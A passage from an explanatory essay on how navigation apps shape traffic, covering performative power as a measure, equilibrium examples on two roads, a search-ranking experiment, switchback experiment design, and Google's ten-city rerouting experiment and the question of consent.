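Field evidence on whole traffic flows is harder to get than evidence on individual drivers. Even with nearly 20,000 users, Wilmink and colleagues could not detect any effect on Amsterdam's traffic, because too few users were on any one road and traffic varied too much from day to day. *Digital Platforms, Power and Work*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that a forecast used by millions of drivers can shape traffic more than a small rival's can. It uses this example to explain performative power, a proposed measure of what the company behind such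 a forecast could change.

When too many drivers act on the same forecast, traffic can overshoot and swing between two roads. A company that causes these swings has a large effect on both roads but doesn't control the traffic on either. To control it, the company would have to anticipate how traffic responds to its own advice, or spread its users over several routes, as the Amsterdam app did.

### How much choice competition leaves

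A routing company might reply that it has to recommend the fastest routes it can find, because drivers would switch to another app if it recommended slow ones.

The two-road example shows how far this reply goes. There, 4,000 drivers choose between a motorway and a town street, and both take 35 minutes when 1,000 cars use the street. If y cars use the street, it is slower than the motorway by

y/40 − 25 minutes

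and a negative result means that it is faster. So for each minute of difference that users tolerate, a company that advised everyone could move 40 cars onto the street or off it. If users tolerated the three minutes that the Amsterdam app allowed, the company could choose any number between 880 and 1,120. It could not go back to the 200 cars of the days before the app, because the motorway would then be 20 minutes slower and users would find out.

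How much extra travel time drivers would tolerate is uncertain. People in the Georgia Tech survey wanted to save three to five minutes before they would change route. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers kept to his usual road unless the alternative was at least ten minutes faster. Drivers who won't change roads to save three minutes may not switch apps for that either. In Helsinki, the slower routes that drivers accepted took 3.7 minutes longer on average, and the app had told them about the extra time. But anyone can compare two apps' estimated arrival times before setting off, and a rival could advertise the difference.

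Cornacchia and colleagues found that navigation services recommended different routes for the same trip because they used different criteria and data. The recommendations had only about 57 percent in common with the fastest routes according to the researchers' own simulator. Some of these differences come from error rather than discretion, but they mean that competition does not force every company to recommend the same "fastest route."

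Rivals can also limit a company without winning over any of its users. Suppose one company advises 2,800 of the 4,000 drivers, and another advises the remaining 1,200 and always recommends the quicker road. The larger company decides to keep all its users off the town street. The street gets faster, so the rival's app sends its own users there until 1,000 of them are on it and both roads again take 35 minutes. The same number of cars pass the houses as before, but all the drivers are now the rival's users.

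If the rival had only 600 users, it could not fill the gap, and the larger company could hold the street at 880 cars by sending just 280 of its own users there. A company's control over a street therefore depends on both its market share and how many other drivers will take whichever road is quicker.

Ownership matters for the same reason. PhoneArena's *Survey reveals that this navigation app is the most popular by far* reports on a survey of more than 1,000 American drivers, in which 70 percent used Google Maps, 27 percent Waze and 25 percent Apple Maps. Google owns Waze, so a driver who switches to it from Google Maps is still taking Google's advice, and Google could in principle change both apps at once.

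### An outcome nobody chose

The town street can end up with 1,000 cars even if nobody at a company wanted that. The number follows from the layout of the roads and from 4,000 people trying to get home. A company could say that it only told each driver the truth, and that the drivers' own choices produced the equilibrium.

This reply rests on a respectable theory of power. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses the view of the political theorists Brian Barry and Keith Dowding that power belongs to agents and not to structures. On their account, someone who gets what they want because it happens to suit a powerful friend is lucky, not powerful. The owner of a petrol station on the town street would be lucky in this sense, because she profits from 800 extra cars a rush hour but did nothing to bring them and could not send them away.

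The company's position is different, because it can change the number of cars on the street. The app adds 800 cars compared with having no app at all. By changing its advice, a company that advised everyone and had three minutes of tolerance could control 120 cars, adding or removing that many compared with ordinary fastest-route advice. Residents who blame the company for all 800 may be right about the cause, but they overestimate how much it could change the traffic without stopping its advice altogether.

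The company is therefore still partly responsible for the traffic, even at equilibrium. If it knows that it could take 120 cars off the street and decides not to, those 120 are there partly because of its decision, even though it did not choose to have the other 880 there.

### Who can resist

Drivers can refuse the advice but usually have little reason to. Residents do have a reason, but the advice isn't given to them, so they can't refuse it. They cannot end the problem by deleting the app from their own phones, and they are usually too few to hurt the company as customers. The premise that those affected cannot easily resist is therefore true of residents.

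A city can override every routing app by closing a street or banning a turn, since no company can then send law-abiding drivers that way. It can also change how many good alternatives the apps have to choose from. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) found that adjusting speed limits on the roads that attract the most traffic can spread drivers over more routes without much loss of efficiency.

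Cities can resist, but this takes far longer than changing a recommendation and requires legal authority that a small town may lack, as Leonia did. Until a city acts, a company can control traffic on a street, but only within the limits of which roads are open. After that, the city has more control over whether cars use the street, and the company keeps some control over where they go instead.

### Applying the definitions

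A radio traffic report can have a large effect if many listeners leave the motorway at once. The presenter can also choose to leave a jam out of the bulletin. But everyone hears the same words, and nobody at the station knows how many cars will turn off or which streets they will use. The station influences drivers and may have some power over them, but it has very little control over any particular street.

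An electronic road sign that recommends a detour reaches only the drivers who pass it, and according to Wilmink and colleagues, a smaller share of them comply than did with the Amsterdam app. Yet the road authority can watch the traffic, change the message and watch again. If enough drivers respond, it can keep a queue below a chosen length, which gives it a modest form of control. A painted sign that the authority has not reviewed for twenty years can still direct thousands of cars, but nobody is controlling them, because nobody is adjusting the sign in response to the traffic.

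A company whose routing app guides a single driver may have a good deal of power over her, especially in an unfamiliar city where she has no route in mind. But it doesn't control her, because she can ignore the directions at any junction without penalty. It doesn't control the traffic through her either, since one car makes almost no difference.

A false closure, like the one that sent traffic from the A9 through Perthshire villages, has a very large effect without being control, because nobody chose the outcome. A company could deliberately empty a road for a few hours by inventing closures, but drivers and reporters would soon notice, and the company would lose the trust that makes drivers follow its routes.

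An app that always recommends the fastest route is the most important case because drivers believe they have something close to it. Such an app can send hundreds of cars onto a town street. But if the company must follow that rule, it can't choose which street, because that depends on the road layout and the day's traffic. The company therefore has little control over traffic, even though its app has a large effect on it.

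The company gains control when it can decide what the app should aim for. According to the University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, Google Maps has introduced a default mode that suggests the route with the lowest carbon dioxide emissions for the driver's own car instead of the fastest one, a switch that could change route choices on a large scale. Drivers are as free as before to ignore the app, but by changing one default, Google has changed which roads many of them will use.

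The Seoul service shows how such decisions enter the calculation. In a Tmap example from Lee and colleagues, the software multiplied the seconds on each stretch by a factor for the type of road, 1.4 for a tunnel and 1.55 for a local road, and then added penalties. A route through a toll tunnel took 405 seconds and scored 1,750 points, including a penalty of 840, presumably for the toll. The free detour took 1,604 seconds and scored 2,967, so the software recommended the tunnel. To reverse that result, the company would have had to raise the penalty from 840 to more than 2,057, and users would surely have noticed a 20-minute detour. A slightly higher factor for local roads would attract much less attention. It would change the recommendation only where two routes were already close, and would keep some of those drivers off back streets all over the city.

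A company has the most room to steer traffic when its app chooses between routes that take nearly the same time. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a ten-city experiment in which Google steered drivers towards alternatives with similar travel times. A driver who loses ten seconds has no reason to refuse the route or try another app. If the company makes the same choice for thousands of drivers, it can move traffic from one road to another of its choosing. It can move only the cars for which the two routes are nearly equal, and rival apps may send other cars into some of the space they leave. Within those limits, though, drivers are unlikely to resist, and people who live on the busier road would have trouble telling the change from an ordinary increase in traffic.

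## How an adviser's power can be measured

Dahl's measure compares two probabilities for one person. A routing company advises millions of people and can change its advice in many ways, so a measure of its power has to cover a whole population and every change open to the company. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed one for digital platforms. They define performative power as the largest average change that a firm could cause in a population by changing what its algorithm does:

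P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the population, |U| is the number of people in it, and u is any one of them. F is the set of actions open to the firm, and f is one of them, for instance a higher penalty for local streets in the route calculation. z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what the same person would do under action f. The function dist measures the difference between the two. E is the expected value, which averages over chance because people don't behave identically every day. The sum Σ adds up these expected distances for everyone in U, and dividing by |U| gives the average per person. The supremum, sup, is the largest average that any action in F could produce, or the ceiling that the averages approach if no single action reaches it.

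Suppose z(u) is 1 if a driver takes the town street and 0 if not, so the distance is 1 if a change to the algorithm makes the driver switch roads and 0 otherwise. The company could make three different changes, which would lead 2, 5 or 9 percent of drivers to switch. Its performative power is then 0.09, the largest of the three shares, even if it never makes any of the changes. The driver in the earlier example of Dahl's M, whose probability of taking the street would rise from 0.1 to 0.6, would add at least 0.5 to the sum.

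### Power without harm or markets

Because P is a distance, it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A company that could take 120 cars off a street past a school gets the same score as one that could add 120. Hardt and his co-authors deliberately treat power and harm as separate concepts, and they take a high value of P as a reason to investigate a firm, not as proof that it has hurt anyone. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) similarly uses one scale for how strongly a prediction changes the world it describes and another for how good or bad the results are. To prove harm, an investigator would have to choose an outcome that matters to people, such as minutes lost or nights of disturbed sleep, and show that the firm's actions make it worse.

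The definition also avoids problems that competition regulators have with free apps. One textbook measure of market power, the Lerner index, compares a firm's price with its marginal cost, but drivers pay nothing for Google Maps. Another, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, uses market shares, so the regulator must first decide who is in the market, including whether built-in car navigation systems and radio traffic reports compete with Waze. Measuring performative power doesn't require that decision. If drivers have other good sources of advice, they will respond less when the app's advice changes, and the measured effect will be smaller. Hardt and colleagues point out that this is true even if the regulator has overlooked a competitor.

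But the regulator still has to choose F, which can be just as contentious. A figure for performative power means little without a list of the actions it covers. If F includes only routes within a minute of the fastest, P may be very small, but if F includes inventing road closures, the company can empty a motorway for an afternoon.

### Monopoly, competition and personalisation

To see how P depends on competition, Hardt and colleagues used a model in which a firm accepts or rejects people according to their features, and people change those features to be accepted. Someone who makes online videos might change their length or description so that the platform promotes them. Acceptance is worth γ to that person, and the best outside option is worth β. The surplus Δγ is γ − β, or zero if the outside option is better. Nobody will spend more than Δγ on changing, which gives a limit on the firm's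 power:

P ≤ 2LΔγ

L is the largest possible ratio between the distance and the burden the change places on the person. The factor of 2 is needed because someone may already have moved as far as Δγ allows in one direction and could then move equally far in the other.

A monopoly has the most power when people have no outside option, because they will then pay up to the full value of the service. A better outside option lowers that limit, and if it is as good as the service, the firm has no power. In roughly the same way, if a routing app saves a driver ten minutes and her own knowledge of the roads would save her seven, the company can waste up to three minutes of her time before she would do better without it.

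Personalisation increases a firm's power. A single rule for everyone affects some people strongly and others hardly at all, depending on how close each person is to the cutoff for acceptance. A firm with a separate rule for each person can get each of them to change their behaviour as much as they are willing to. This is one reason to expect a routing app to have more power than a road sign, which shows every passing driver the same message.

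Competition can remove performative power entirely. In a simple version of the model, two firms offer identical services and people always choose the better offer. Each firm's power falls to zero at equilibrium, because a firm that demanded more than the minimum would lose everyone to the other. Similarly, in a classic result about prices, competition between two sellers of the same product is enough to eliminate all profit.

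It depends heavily on people switching for the slightest advantage. Hardt and colleagues also consider a market in which people choose among C firms at random. Each firm then has 1/C of a monopoly's power, or a quarter if there are four, and if the firms collude, their power adds up. Routing probably lies between these cases. Cornacchia and colleagues found that the routes recommended by different navigation services were 68 to 97 percent similar, so the services are close but imperfect substitutes. Many drivers also don't compare them before each trip. Since Google owns both Google Maps and Waze, an investigator should add their power together.

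Performative power also affects what a company can gain from its predictions. A company without it can only predict what people will do, while one with a lot of it can also steer them towards behaviour that suits the company. For example, a routing company that wants accurate arrival times could improve its forecasts or send more drivers along roads where travel times are easy to forecast. Hardt and colleagues prove that P limits the extra gain from steering.

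### An experiment on web search

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applies the definition by measuring how much a search engine can redirect clicks by rearranging its results. The question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

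The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension that changed the results pages in users' browsers. They recruited 85 people they trusted, in person or by email. When a participant searched on Google, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and revealed the results, all in about 40 milliseconds. One arrangement left the page as it was. The other six swapped two of the top three results, hid shopping boxes or all the ads at the top, or combined a swap with hiding. The researchers ignored each person's first four days, when participants might still have been thinking about the experiment.

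The study recorded 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024 and used 45,625 of them. Google's top result normally got 43 percent of the clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, it got 24 percent, a loss of about 44 percent of its clicks. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half. On the roughly 3 percent of searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, a lower place combined with ads and boxes reduced the result's clicks by 66 percent.

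If z is 1 when someone clicks the usual top result and 0 otherwise, the fall from 43 to 24 percent means that performative power over that choice is at least 0.19. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, but Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than other results did when they were moved there, so participants weren't clicking blindly. The main weakness is the sample, because the participants were people the researchers could reach, not a cross-section of the public, and the test on Microsoft's Bing covered only about 600 searches.

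To turn clicks into power over a whole business, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues multiplied several shares. Suppose 80 percent of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and 70 percent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. The 66 percent loss applies to first place, and the researchers assumed a loss a fifth smaller as a cautious average for both places. Google could then redirect

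0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

or about 30 percent of the site's visitors.

### A routing example

The same method gives a rough figure for a routing app. In an invented city, 60 percent of drivers use one app, 80 percent of them follow its advice, and 30 percent of trips have an alternative that is nearly as fast as the best route. If the company recommended the alternative wherever there was one, it could move

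0.60 × 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.144

or 14.4 percent of trips. Out of 10,000 trips, 6,000 use the app, 4,800 follow it, and 1,440 take a different route.

The table shows how the result changes with a rival app or a longer permitted delay. These numbers are invented too.

| Case | Adoption | Compliance | Trips with an acceptable alternative | Trips the company can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 30% | 14.4% |
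| A rival takes a third of the users | 40% | 80% | 30% | 9.6% |
| Users stay, but would leave over all but the smallest delays | 60% | 80% | 10% | 4.8% |
| Longer delay permitted | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24.0% |
| Longer delay permitted, and more drivers refuse | 60% | 60% | 50% | 18.0% |
| Longer delay permitted, and most drivers refuse | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12.0% |

A rival can therefore reduce the company's power without taking any of its users, if the threat of losing them limits the company to the closest alternatives. In the last row, longer detours move only 12 percent because so many drivers refuse them. The company's power doesn't fall, though, because it could still offer only the short detours and move 14.4 percent. Permitting a longer delay adds actions to F, so the largest effect in F can't decrease.

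Multiplying the three shares is accurate only if they are unrelated. If most trips with good alternatives are short local ones, which people often drive without an app, the true figure is lower. The result also depends on what counts as compliance. In the 65 trips that Samson and Sumi recorded, drivers started on the recommended route 57 percent of the time but followed it throughout on only 12 trips, or 18 percent. Using these figures instead of 80 percent gives about 10 percent and 3 percent. The 3 percent estimate is probably too low, because a driver who leaves the route for one block may follow the app for the rest of the trip.

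The share of trips that have an alternative route can limit an adviser's power, even when nearly every driver follows its advice. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) simulated traffic and air pollution in Schattdorf, a Swiss village with several parallel streets. Rerouting 5 percent of vehicles in each six-minute interval reduced nitrogen dioxide around homes, but rerouting 10 or 15 percent achieved little more, because the vehicles with a faster alternative had already switched. This was a single simulation run, but the reason for the limit is general. A routing company has almost nothing to recommend in a village with only one through road.

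### Why testing individual drivers misleads

In the search experiment, the researchers could randomise each search separately because one person's click hardly affects what another person clicks. But a driver who changes route changes the travel time of everyone on both roads, an effect statisticians call interference.

In the two-road example, a small test would exaggerate the app's benefit more than fourfold. Before the app, 200 drivers take the town street in 19 minutes and 3,800 take the motorway in 39. Suppose the company gives the app to 100 motorway drivers chosen at random, and all of them move to the street. The street now takes 21 minutes and the motorway 38.5, so app users appear to save 17.5 minutes compared with drivers still on the motorway. If the company then gives the app to everyone, both roads take 35 minutes and the former motorway drivers save only four. The test would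 also not show the 16 minutes that each of the original 200 street drivers loses, or nearly all of the 800 extra cars passing the houses on the street.

Companies often deal with interference by treating a whole city as one unit. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) gives the example of a ride-hailing company testing a new way of setting fares in a large city. Passengers with new fares would compete for the same cars as passengers with old ones, so the company runs a switchback experiment, in which the whole city alternates between the two systems. On the two roads, comparing days when everyone has the app with days when nobody does would give the correct average saving of three minutes. Counters on the town street would record the extra cars whether or not their drivers used the app. Google used a switchback in its ten-city experiment, alternating between normal and altered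 routing on consecutive days, and found slightly faster traffic with the altered routes.

Alternating days conveniently means that each Monday with the new routing is followed a week later by a Monday without it, because a week has an odd number of days. But *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that outcomes close in time are correlated because of weather, traffic and other outside factors. Snow can affect a whole week, which then provides much less evidence than seven unrelated days would.

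Drivers also remember what they learned the day before. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), a paper on internet traffic, recommends switchbacks for systems in which users slow each other down, but warns of this kind of carryover. If 400 drivers who found the town street on an app day kept using it when the app was off, counters would record 1,000 cars on app days and 600 on other days, a difference of 400 instead of the true 800. Switching weekly instead of daily gives habits more time to fade, but leaves only 26 periods to compare in six months instead of about 180.

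### What a measured effect leaves out

Even a perfect switchback tests only the change that the company chose to make. Since P is the largest effect of any action in F, the effect of one action is a lower bound on P. According to Arora and Kreidieh, fewer than 2 percent of the observed trips in Google's experiment received altered recommendations. Google's power over traffic is therefore at least as large as the effect in that experiment, and a small effect would not prove that its power is small.

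Even large existing records can fail to show how much an app's advice changes drivers' routes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that an algorithm's predictions usually follow directly from its inputs, which can make the effect of the predictions impossible to separate from the effect of those inputs. For example, an app recommends a side street when the motorway is jammed, which is also when drivers would look for one themselves. The records would show many drivers leaving the motorway on such days, but not how many left because of the advice.

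Sometimes a cut-off in the algorithm solves part of this problem. Suppose an app recommends route B as soon as route A becomes one minute slower. Drivers who would lose 59 seconds on A and drivers who would lose 61 are in almost the same position but get different advice, so a difference in their choices is probably due to the app. Hardt and colleagues cite a study that used such a cut-off to compare the first and second places for search ads, and found that first place raised clicks by about a fifth. This works for routes only if the company recorded what it recommended as well as where people drove. The method compares individual drivers, so it can't show what would happen if everyone's advice changed.

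### Drivers or residents

The choice of population can change the measured power more than any error in the data. In the two-road example, 1,000 cars use the town street and 3,000 use the motorway at equilibrium, and one company advises every driver. Drivers tolerate three minutes of delay, so the company can set the number of cars on the street anywhere between 880 and 1,120, which changes the traffic for residents by up to 12 percent. But it could also move all 1,000 street drivers to the motorway and send 1,120 others down the street instead. Then 2,120 of the 4,000 drivers would take a different road, and performative power over drivers' routes would be 0.53. A company that sold advertising along the motorway might care about the second figure, but residents have no reason to care which drivers use their street.

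In a large city, an average can hide a large local effect. Suppose a million people drive each day and a company sends 500 of them down a street that used to have 500 cars. Averaged over all drivers, the change is only 0.0005, but traffic on that street has doubled. Averaging over all the city's residents would also hide the change. To measure a company's power over a neighbourhood, an investigator has to define the population as the people who live there.

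In the Schattdorf simulation, rerouting lowered nitrogen dioxide near homes but barely changed carbon monoxide, so the same detours look important or trivial depending on which gas the researcher measures.

Performative power also doesn't measure control as defined earlier. A company whose forecasts make traffic swing between two roads would score very high even if it couldn't choose the result. To test for control, an investigator could ask the company to name a target in advance, such as 900 cars an hour on a certain street, and then measure how closely traffic matches the target and for how long.

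### Other measures

Most other measures of an adviser's power capture one part of the multiplication in the routing example.

Market share, a proxy for adoption, is the easiest measure to find, but it includes people who have the app and rarely open it. It also doesn't show whether the app can affect routes. If a valley has only one road, a company has no power over drivers' routes there, even if every driver uses its app. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, makes a similar point that power in search requires both a large market share and a strong effect on each user.

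Compliance is harder to measure and, as Dahl's chameleon shows, easy to misread. It is most informative just after the advice changes, because drivers who follow the new route have given up the one they were taking.

Tolerated delay, the extra time drivers accept before they refuse a route or change apps, comes closer to measuring what a company could do on purpose. An experimenter could find the limit by offering slightly slower routes and watching when drivers refuse, but the limit depends on whether drivers know about the delay. The Helsinki app told drivers about the extra time and the good cause behind it. Drivers who don't know might accept a longer delay until they find out.

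How hard it is to switch apps affects how much delay people will tolerate. Installing a second routing app is free and takes a minute, but evidence from web search suggests that people may not bother. The economist Hunt Allcott and co-authors changed people's default search engine from Google to Bing and found that many did not switch back, a result they consider consistent with persistent inattention. Drivers may be more attentive, because an app that makes them late is more annoying than a slightly worse search result, but that would need to be tested.

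Outages and errors are natural experiments because they change an app's advice without a researcher's involvement. They affect all of the app's users at once, so the results include interference between drivers, and nobody needs the company's permission to study them. An outage would come closest to showing how traffic differs with and without the app's advice, but it would probably understate the difference because drivers remember routes and can open another app. Errors such as false road closures, as explained earlier, are a poor guide to how drivers respond to ordinary advice. Outages and errors are also rare and brief, and they are useful only if someone was already counting cars before they began.

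### Who has the data

The companies have nearly all the data a good measurement requires: what the app recommended, which alternatives it considered, where the driver went, and how all of this changed when the company updated its software. Only they can change the advice for a whole city. Cities have traffic counters at fixed points and know when they closed a lane or changed a traffic light, so they can see the total effect on a street but not the decisions behind it.

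An outsider can still learn a good deal about the advice. *What happens when you remove rush-hour travel lanes?* (2025), a blog post about a city's trial of a new street layout, describes a short program the blogger wrote to request travel times from Google's routing service. City staff apparently planned to look them up on Google Maps by hand. The service allows up to 10,000 free queries a month, enough to check 13 routes every hour, day and night. An auditor could use the same method to estimate how many trips have an alternative nearly as fast, and to notice when the app starts recommending a different street. The auditor could not learn from this how many people follow the recommendation, and the service's answers might differ from those the app gives a particular driver.

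The auditor would need volunteers to measure compliance. Samson and Sumi's participants recorded their phone screens and carried a dashboard camera, so the researchers could compare each recommendation with the route the driver took. An auditor could also imitate the browser extension, using software that reorders the suggested routes on volunteers' phones. A few hundred volunteers would be too few to alter traffic, so the experiment would be safe to run, but it could measure only the app's influence on individual drivers, not its effect on a street.

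A regulator would have to involve the company to do that. It could require the company to log its recommendations and run a switchback test on days the regulator picks, while the city counts cars on main roads, side streets and the streets just outside the test area. The regulator should also choose which change to test, because the company could pick one with small effects, and the lower bound would then be true but of little use.

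## Google's ten-city experiment and who may set the goal

Google has already run a citywide test of this kind, and the company itself chose the roads and the change to the algorithm. Over six months it altered the advice Google Maps gave in ten large American cities, including Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago and Atlanta, and measured how traffic responded. It was testing network-aware routing, which weighs how each recommendation affects other traffic as well as the driver who receives it. The results appeared in Nature Cities in June 2026, and two Google engineers, Arora and Kreidieh, published a summary in July.

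### How Google changed the advice

In each city, the researchers picked about 100 stretches of road that regularly jammed or carried very heavy traffic at busy times. On alternate days, the software added a penalty to those stretches when it compared routes. On the other days, it calculated routes as usual.

Suppose a trip over one of these stretches takes 22 minutes and a trip on a similar road takes 22.5. The app would normally recommend the first route, but if the software adds a one-minute penalty to the busy stretch, it counts that route as 23 minutes and recommends the second. It still recommends the busy stretch to a driver whose only alternative takes 30 minutes. The penalty works like a toll, except that drivers aren't charged, and it diverts those who lose the least time by switching.

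The change applied to every trip that would have crossed one of the chosen stretches, and the software favoured alternatives with similar travel times on similar types of road. The advice changed for fewer than 2 percent of the trips that Google observed. In a city with a million observed trips a day, that would be fewer than 20,000 trips.

One co-author is Alexandre Bayen, whose 2018 proposal in Route Fifty for spreading drivers out depended on rival companies cooperating. Google spread drivers out without its rivals' help, and its share of drivers was evidently large enough to have a small effect.

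### What happened to traffic

On the chosen stretches, speeds rose by about 2 percent and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1.0 percent. A car that had been travelling there at 30 kilometres an hour would save 2.4 seconds per kilometre. Across all the affected roads, including those that took the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent in the morning and afternoon peaks.

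The news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), adds that travel times fell by 0.7 percent, or about eight seconds on a 20-minute trip. The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways and speeds there rose by about 4.6 percent. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at the University of California, Los Angeles, who took no part in the study, called it a "pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea". He said that diverting a few vehicles from a busy road on the verge of a long delay has a noticeable, though not gigantic, effect.

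Estimates of the environmental benefit differ. Arora and Kreidieh write that each city could save thousands of tons of carbon dioxide a year. SFGate reports a saving of about 1,000 metric tons a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles, and Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, treats a similar figure as the saving per city. Even the highest of these estimates is tiny for a city with millions of cars.

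Effects this small are hard to separate from the ordinary ups and downs of traffic. Google used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effect for each city and each hour but lets the estimates inform one another. In its simplest form, such a model combines a city's own result with the average for all the cities:

estimate = w × city's own result + (1 − w) × average of all cities

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

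Here τ is how much the true effect varies from city to city, and σ is the uncertainty in the city's own result, so a more precise result gets a larger w. Suppose the average is 2 percent and τ is 1. A city with a measured gain of 6 percent but an uncertainty of 3 gets a w of 0.1, and its estimate falls to 2.4 percent. A city with a measured gain of 4 percent and an uncertainty of only 0.5 gets a w of 0.8, and its estimate falls only to 3.6 percent.

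The model produces a range of possible effects with a probability for each. Google reports the medians, so according to the model the true effect is as likely to be above each figure as below it. Borrowing information between cities makes the estimates steadier but can hide an exception. If the change had backfired in one city with noisy data, the model would have pulled that city's estimate towards the others.

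Google also chose cities that were congested and had suitable data, and these may respond differently from a small town with two parallel roads.

### What the experiment shows about Google's power

Google, a private company, shifted traffic across whole cities by changing how its software ranked routes. This comes close to control in the sense used earlier, because Google picked the places where it wanted less traffic and got faster roads on the days when the change was on. But it aimed only for an improvement and did not try to hold a road at a particular number of cars. The experiment also did not test how well Google could overcome resistance, because there is no sign that anyone resisted.

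The effect was small because the researchers kept the change small. They changed only trips with a close alternative route, so the result is a lower bound on Google's power to affect traffic.

Bayen told SFGate that if the intervention works too well, induced demand fills the roads again. "You cannot be too successful," he said, so the team had "only operated at the margin". SFGate explains that the improvements should matter in total but be too small for people to notice and drive more. If he is right, there is a limit to how much network-aware routing can reduce congestion, however good the software, at least in cities where many more people would drive if the roads were clearer.

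### The roads that received the cars

In Atlanta, Google's change moved cars from the central highway onto many roads, mostly around the edge of the region, each of which had a smaller increase in traffic. By contrast, ordinary app advice concentrated traffic on fewer roads in Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations of Italian cities.

Arora and Kreidieh conclude that the gains "benefit all road users", including people who don't use the app. This is plausible for highway drivers, since fewer cars on the highway let everyone there move faster, with or without the app. But an average gain doesn't prove that everyone gained. Suppose 100 stretches of road speed up by 2 percent and 300 others slow down by 0.2 percent. The average over all 400 is a gain of 0.35 percent, the same as Google's figure, even though three quarters of them got slower. The engineers write that the outlying roads kept up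 their speeds while absorbing more cars, so such slowdowns were probably not widespread, though they could still have happened on particular roads.

Speed is also a poor measure of how traffic affects the people who live there, as Théophile Cabannes's distinction between traffic capacity and planning capacity shows. Google thanks him, among others, for working on the experiment, but its summary includes no measure of noise, crashes or residents' complaints.

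The preference for similar types of road should give residents some protection by keeping highway traffic off back streets. It helps less when the congested road is a city street, because cars diverted to another city street presumably pass other people's homes. SFGate reports that the experiment covered both highways and city streets.

### Whether Google needed permission

SFGate asked Google whether it had informed the city authorities or the drivers it rerouted, and Google declined to comment. The company may still have told some of them, but if the cities had agreed, it could easily have said so.

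The conservative site RedState was less restrained, running an article by Smith (2026) under the headline *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. The headline makes the lack of consent the main point. "The long way" overstates what most drivers can have lost, since a route can be longer in kilometres and take about the same time. Drivers could also pick another route on the screen, as Roepel points out.

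A defender of the experiment could add that app companies change their algorithms all the time without asking anyone. No version of the software is neutral, because each one sends cars down some roads and not others. If Google needs permission to treat a congested highway as a minute slower when choosing routes, it would seem to need permission for an ordinary update that moves just as many cars.

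An ordinary update is supposed to give the driver a better route, but in the experiment the software sometimes passed over the route it would normally have recommended so that other people could travel faster. A driver who assumed that the top suggestion was the best one for her was therefore sometimes slightly wrong. Few people would mind losing twenty seconds this way, and many would be glad to help if they knew about it. A short note on the screen would have been enough to tell them.

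Telling drivers beforehand might have changed how they behaved and made the results harder to interpret. That is a reason to tell them afterwards, but not to keep the experiment from a city's traffic department. A department that doesn't know about the experiment might retime its traffic lights in response to a change in traffic that disappears the next day.

Residents can't refuse advice given to other people, and the app has no way to ask them whether they agree. In practice, they can agree or object only through a public authority that represents them.

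### Three possible goals

A routing app could aim for the shortest trip for each driver, the lowest total travel time for all drivers, or whatever a public authority considers most important, such as quiet residential streets. The table applies these goals to the earlier example, in which 4,000 drivers choose between a motorway and a town street. For the authority's goal, each car on the street is again assumed to harm residents as much as ten lost minutes. The table also includes a compromise in which the software counts each minute of delay to other drivers as half a minute.

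| Goal | Cars on the street | Motorway trip (minutes) | Street trip (minutes) | Extra time on the motorway (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver's own time | 1,000 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0 |
| Compromise, delay to others at half weight | 933 | 35.3 | 33.7 | 1.7 |
| Total time of all drivers | 900 | 35.5 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| Drivers' time and harm to residents | 700 | 36.5 | 29.0 | 7.5 |

A company that minimises each driver's own travel time serves the person who chose its app, and she can check the result by comparing its arrival times with a rival app's. If the app instead minimises total travel time for all drivers, no driver can tell from her own trip whether a detour helped anyone. A company could send cars past an advertiser's restaurant and describe the detour as good for the network.

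The compromise would be easier for drivers to accept than the full system optimum, and it achieves 89 percent of the optimum's saving in total time. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González (2016) found a similar result in models of real cities. They varied the weight that a central routing scheme gave to the common good, and found that moderate weight was enough for significant savings.

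Drivers have to give up much more to spare the residents. Each of the 3,300 people on the motorway could save 7.5 minutes by switching to the street, so the arrangement lasts only while nearly all of them choose to stay there.

Taking turns is one way to make it fairer. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) proposes a schedule that keeps traffic at the system optimum while rotating drivers between the fast and slow routes over many days, so that everyone benefits. Drivers could download a month's schedule in advance, and their cars would not have to be connected to one another. On the two roads, each driver would take the street on 9 days out of 40.

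With the same idea, it seems the residents' goal would add surprisingly little travel time. If each driver took the street on 7 days out of 40, it would always carry 700 cars, and the average trip would be only 11 seconds longer than at the user equilibrium. Rotation spreads the extra time evenly, but a driver would still be tempted to break the schedule on each of the other 33 days, because doing so would get them home 7.5 minutes sooner.

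### Whether drivers would agree

In Vosough and Roncoli's study in Helsinki and Amsterdam, the two cities set the goals, and an app built by TomTom told drivers about the delay. When a slower route avoided schools or residential areas, the driver saw both travel times and could open a message in which the city asked her to take the slower route. Drivers who took it received a thank-you on arrival.

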